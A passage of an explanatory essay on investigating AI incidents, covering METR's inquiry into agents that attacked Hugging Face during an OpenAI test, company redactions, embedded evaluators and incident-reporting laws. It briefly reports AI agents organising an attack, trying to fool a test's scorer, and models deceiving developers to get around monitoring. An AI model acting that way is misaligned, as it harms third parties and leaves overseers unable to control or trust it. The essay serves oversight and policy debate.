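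OpenAI's redactions limit how much readers can check. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except in the places METR marked.

At Anthropic, METR is to examine the incidents that led the company to revise its diagnosis in September. The first eight weeks would have ended in early November, but METR does not seem to have published a report on these incidents by late that month. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concerns how much AI speeds up the company's research. That report is separate from METR's inquiry into the hacking, as The Indian Express points out in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its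 own development?*

In the November report, METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. METR was allowed to say so, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up too.

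A company may also have the right to redact a review and not use it. The terms for Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, let Anthropic redact any part of the review or stop its publication. The reviewers report that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. But an evaluator who knows that the company can block a review may write it more cautiously from the start.

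### Who controls the finding

A company that sets the scope of an inquiry can keep a subject out of the findings even if everything in the report is true. At OpenAI, the agreed dates excluded the message board in May. They included the alert of 27 June, but METR's inquiry covered the behaviour of agents and not OpenAI's own investigation process. A reader of METR's report could learn in great detail how agents organised an attack, but almost nothing about why people had let the earlier run continue.

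Politicians have raised similar objections. Senator Josh Hawley, who opened an inquiry in September 2026, called OpenAI's handling of the test reckless and complained that its own report had "redacted many important details", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He gave the company until 1 October to answer 16 questions and hand over records (The Next Web, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*). TechSpot reports that Senator Richard Blumenthal asked about restrictions on the independent investigators.

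Evaluators also depend on the companies to invite them back. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) quotes the complaint that "you have to stay on their good side". METR takes no payment from OpenAI for such work, though it accepted free use of the company's models. Even so, METR says it was aware that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. But it stands by its substantive conclusions.

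METR replies to its critics that early, voluntary access produces evidence and sets a precedent. OpenAI shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts while its own inquiry was still under way, and METR used them to correct the first explanation of the agents' motives. Platformer notes that nobody had required OpenAI to publish this much detail. A stricter investigator without an invitation would have had only what the two companies chose to publish.

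The value of the precedent is less certain. OpenAI's example may make it embarrassing for the next company to refuse similar access, but a company with more to hide has more reason to refuse. Companies that do grant access may also copy the investigation's narrow scope. METR's findings about the agents deserve considerable weight because it had the records and tested how complete they were, but the fact that it said nothing about OpenAI's managers should not count in their favour.

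### Embedded evaluators

Companies have since begun to admit evaluators for longer periods, before anything has gone wrong. An embedded evaluator works inside the company with some of the access employees have. If an incident happens, the evaluator may already know where the records are and which are missing.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that the company had started giving a team from METR such access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, model architecture or legally privileged information. METR may publicly question any redaction, as long as it doesn't reveal what the company removed. Anthropic's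 other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest of three tiers, where evaluators need the company's approval to publish.

Excluding privileged material could matter after an incident, because companies often have their lawyers direct the investigation. OpenAI says it hired outside experts, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to assist its lawyers. In US law, privilege protects communications with lawyers and much of the work done for them, but not the underlying facts. An embedded evaluator could therefore read the original alert, but perhaps not the best analysis of why staff dismissed it.

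OpenAI announced its own arrangements in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November, the day California sued. It chose four organisations.

| Evaluator | Task at OpenAI | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | A narrower scope than METR had proposed |
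| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with no publication of results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Analysis of models' internals during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work in public. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes what Transluce expects to publish and the conditions its staff will work under.

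The rule on conversations with staff matters especially in an incident audit. Apollo can't publish information from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer says that a manager told her to ignore an alert. If there is no written record and OpenAI declines to confirm the conversation, Apollo can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something, but not what the engineer said. OpenAI can reasonably want to keep rumours out of a published report, but the rule also gives it a say over evidence that only its employees can supply.

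thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall well short of a pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. The evaluators have no access to the company's internal chat, and none of them is to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired, and who had worked closely on METR's Hugging Face inquiry, say the arrangement makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants to hide. OpenAI's stated reason for dismissing them was inappropriate sharing of information in an outside safety collaboration. Whatever the merits of those dismissals, they could make other employees less willing to talk.

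OpenAI describes the work as a first phase. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's argument that the access lets assessors find failures the company may not have anticipated.

The dispute over independence concerns both money and who chooses the evaluators. Anthropic's criteria exclude evaluators who hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR reported in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million over six months, so it doesn't need fees from the companies it examines. But Reuters reports experts' concern that Anthropic and OpenAI still choose who reviews them. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says that six people are too few to audit a frontier AI laboratory and compares them unfavourably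 with the teams of examiners who work inside large banks.

### What an accident board can do

Aviation and road accident boards can investigate an operator without being invited. The NTSB, which investigated the Tempe crash, is independent of US transport regulators. By law it can enter an accident scene, inspect and test vehicles and equipment, examine records, and subpoena documents and testimony.

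The National Transportation Safety Board relies on companies for technical expertise. Under its party system, the manufacturer and operator may send technical staff to help gather facts. Their lawyers and insurers can't take part, and the companies don't write the analysis or decide the probable cause. The board also controls what the parties release during the inquiry. In 2018 it removed Tesla from an investigation of a fatal crash in California because the company had published information about the crash prematurely. At OpenAI, by contrast, the company controlled what investigators released.

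US aviation rules also require an aircraft's operator to preserve the wreckage and all records of an accident until the board takes custody or releases them. People may move wreckage only for a few reasons, such as rescuing someone, and where possible must first make sketches, notes and photographs. An AI operator faces a similar conflict between safety and preserving evidence. In July, OpenAI wiped and rebuilt compromised machines to shut the agents out. It had preserved the package server's storage on 5 July and locked down the research model's weights later that month, but both were its own decisions.

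Accident boards give up the power to punish in exchange for this access. The NTSB can recommend changes but can't impose them, and US law bars the use of its reports in civil lawsuits for damages. These limits are meant to make people more willing to speak frankly. A lawsuit such as California's makes them less willing, because anything OpenAI's staff admit may help the state win penalties. But the state can ask a judge to enforce its subpoenas and order OpenAI to change its practices. Both kinds of investigation are needed, and a single body would struggle to do both.

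An accident board for AI would need some powers that the NTSB doesn't need, such as the access to models and training data that METR proposed. It would also need staff who could use this access without leaking secrets that might help attackers or competitors. Transport accident boards already handle confidential designs, which suggests that companies' worries about trade secrets are a reason to regulate disclosure rather than let each company decide what to disclose.

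### Duties to report and preserve

The EU, California and New York have laws that require developers of the most capable models to report some incidents.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Yes, for general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Yes, since January 2026 | From January 2027 |
| Report to | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A state office |
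| Deadline | Without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice sets limits of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |

An operator's legal duties after an incident depend partly on the law's definitions. California's law covers a loss of control over a model if it causes death or bodily injury. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, but it might qualify under another part of the definition. That part covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. A developer could argue that agents trying to fool a test's scorer don't meet that condition. The EU's duties apply to providers that put models on the European market, so it is less clear whether they cover a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

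None of the three laws requires an operator to preserve everything until an investigator arrives, as the aviation rule does. The EU's rules come closest. Its code of practice asks signatories to keep documentation of a serious incident for at least five years. Under the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring or medicine, must inform the authorities before altering a system in ways that could affect a later evaluation of the incident's causes. However, the EU has postponed its main requirements for such systems until at least December 2027. The two state laws set reporting deadlines but have no comparable rule on preserving the model, its environment or its logs after an incident.

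General law fills part of this gap. In the United States, a company that reasonably expects a lawsuit must preserve relevant evidence, and destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime. But a company might not expect a lawsuit in the first days after an incident, when logs expire and engineers rebuild machines.

None of these laws automatically brings in an outside investigator, either. The European Commission can demand documents, request access to a general-purpose model and its source code, and evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It may use these powers after an incident but doesn't have to. California and New York require a report, but an investigation follows only if officials use their general powers, as California's attorney general did with his subpoenas.

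Some proposals would go further. In July 2026, Public Citizen's *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident* called for a congressional investigation and for lawmakers to consider independent oversight by statute. A bipartisan House bill, described in an account republished by Rep. Lieu's office, would require independent security audits of the most powerful models by auditors whom the Department of Commerce would accredit. California's legislature has passed SB 813, a bill on independent verification organisations, as CSIS notes in *METR Investigates OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident and California Legislature Advances IVO Framework*. Accreditation would partly answer the complaint that companies choose their own reviewers, but an auditor who arrives after an incident would still depend on whatever evidence the operator had kept.
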